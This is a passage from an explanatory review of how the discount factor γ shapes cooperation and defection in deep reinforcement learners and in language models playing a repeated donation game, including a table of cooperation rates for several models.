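The timing of rewards explains the result for Gathering. Suppose attacking means missing one apple now but collecting two extra apples 20 steps later. The later apples are worth 1.64 immediate apples at γ = 0.99 but only 0.24 at γ = 0.9, so only the more patient learner gains by attacking. A high γ favours cooperation when the costs of defection come late, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but can favour aggression when the benefits of attacking come late.

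This doesn't readily explain Wolfpack, where waiting for the other wolf also delays a larger reward. Leibo and colleagues suggest a reason for the effect of γ in Gathering but not for its effect in Wolfpack. They found that learners defected less in both games when they trained on a larger store of past experience. Like a low α, a larger store makes behaviour depend on a longer stretch of the past, but the experiment did not vary α. The default networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units, so the results illustrate a mechanism but are a poor guide to how much γ would matter in modern systems.

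Other deep learners have responded to γ in the opposite way. The review by Zheng and colleagues describes a prisoner's dilemma model with deep Q-networks in which raising γ enlarged clusters of cooperators until the whole population cooperated. So the use of a neural network does not by itself determine whether patience promotes cooperation.

### Language models told a discount factor

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, told language models the value of γ instead of training them with it. Nine copies of a model played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. They changed partners between rounds, and each recipient sent the whole group a message about the donor's behaviour. The instructions described an endless game, but the researchers stopped it after 36 rounds. The usual threshold for cooperation, γ = c/b, is 0.2 here.

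The table shows how often donors cooperated for five of the eight models.

| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini followed the theory closely. Neither cooperated at γ = 0.99 without the public messages, when future partners could not know how a donor had behaved. Llama 4 Maverick cooperated less at γ = 0.5 than at 0.1, and GPT-4o Mini almost always cooperated.

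These models reasoned about γ as a number. In its written reasoning at γ = 0.1, DeepSeek compared the gain of 1 from defecting with the discounted loss from a bad reputation, then chose to defect. Its network weights did not change during the game, so the experiment had no equivalent of α.

A Q-learner does not make this comparison explicitly. Its γ enters every update, so raising γ can also make errors last longer and slow learning. Telling a language model that γ is higher has no such effect, and the model can ignore the number, as GPT-4o Mini appears to have done.
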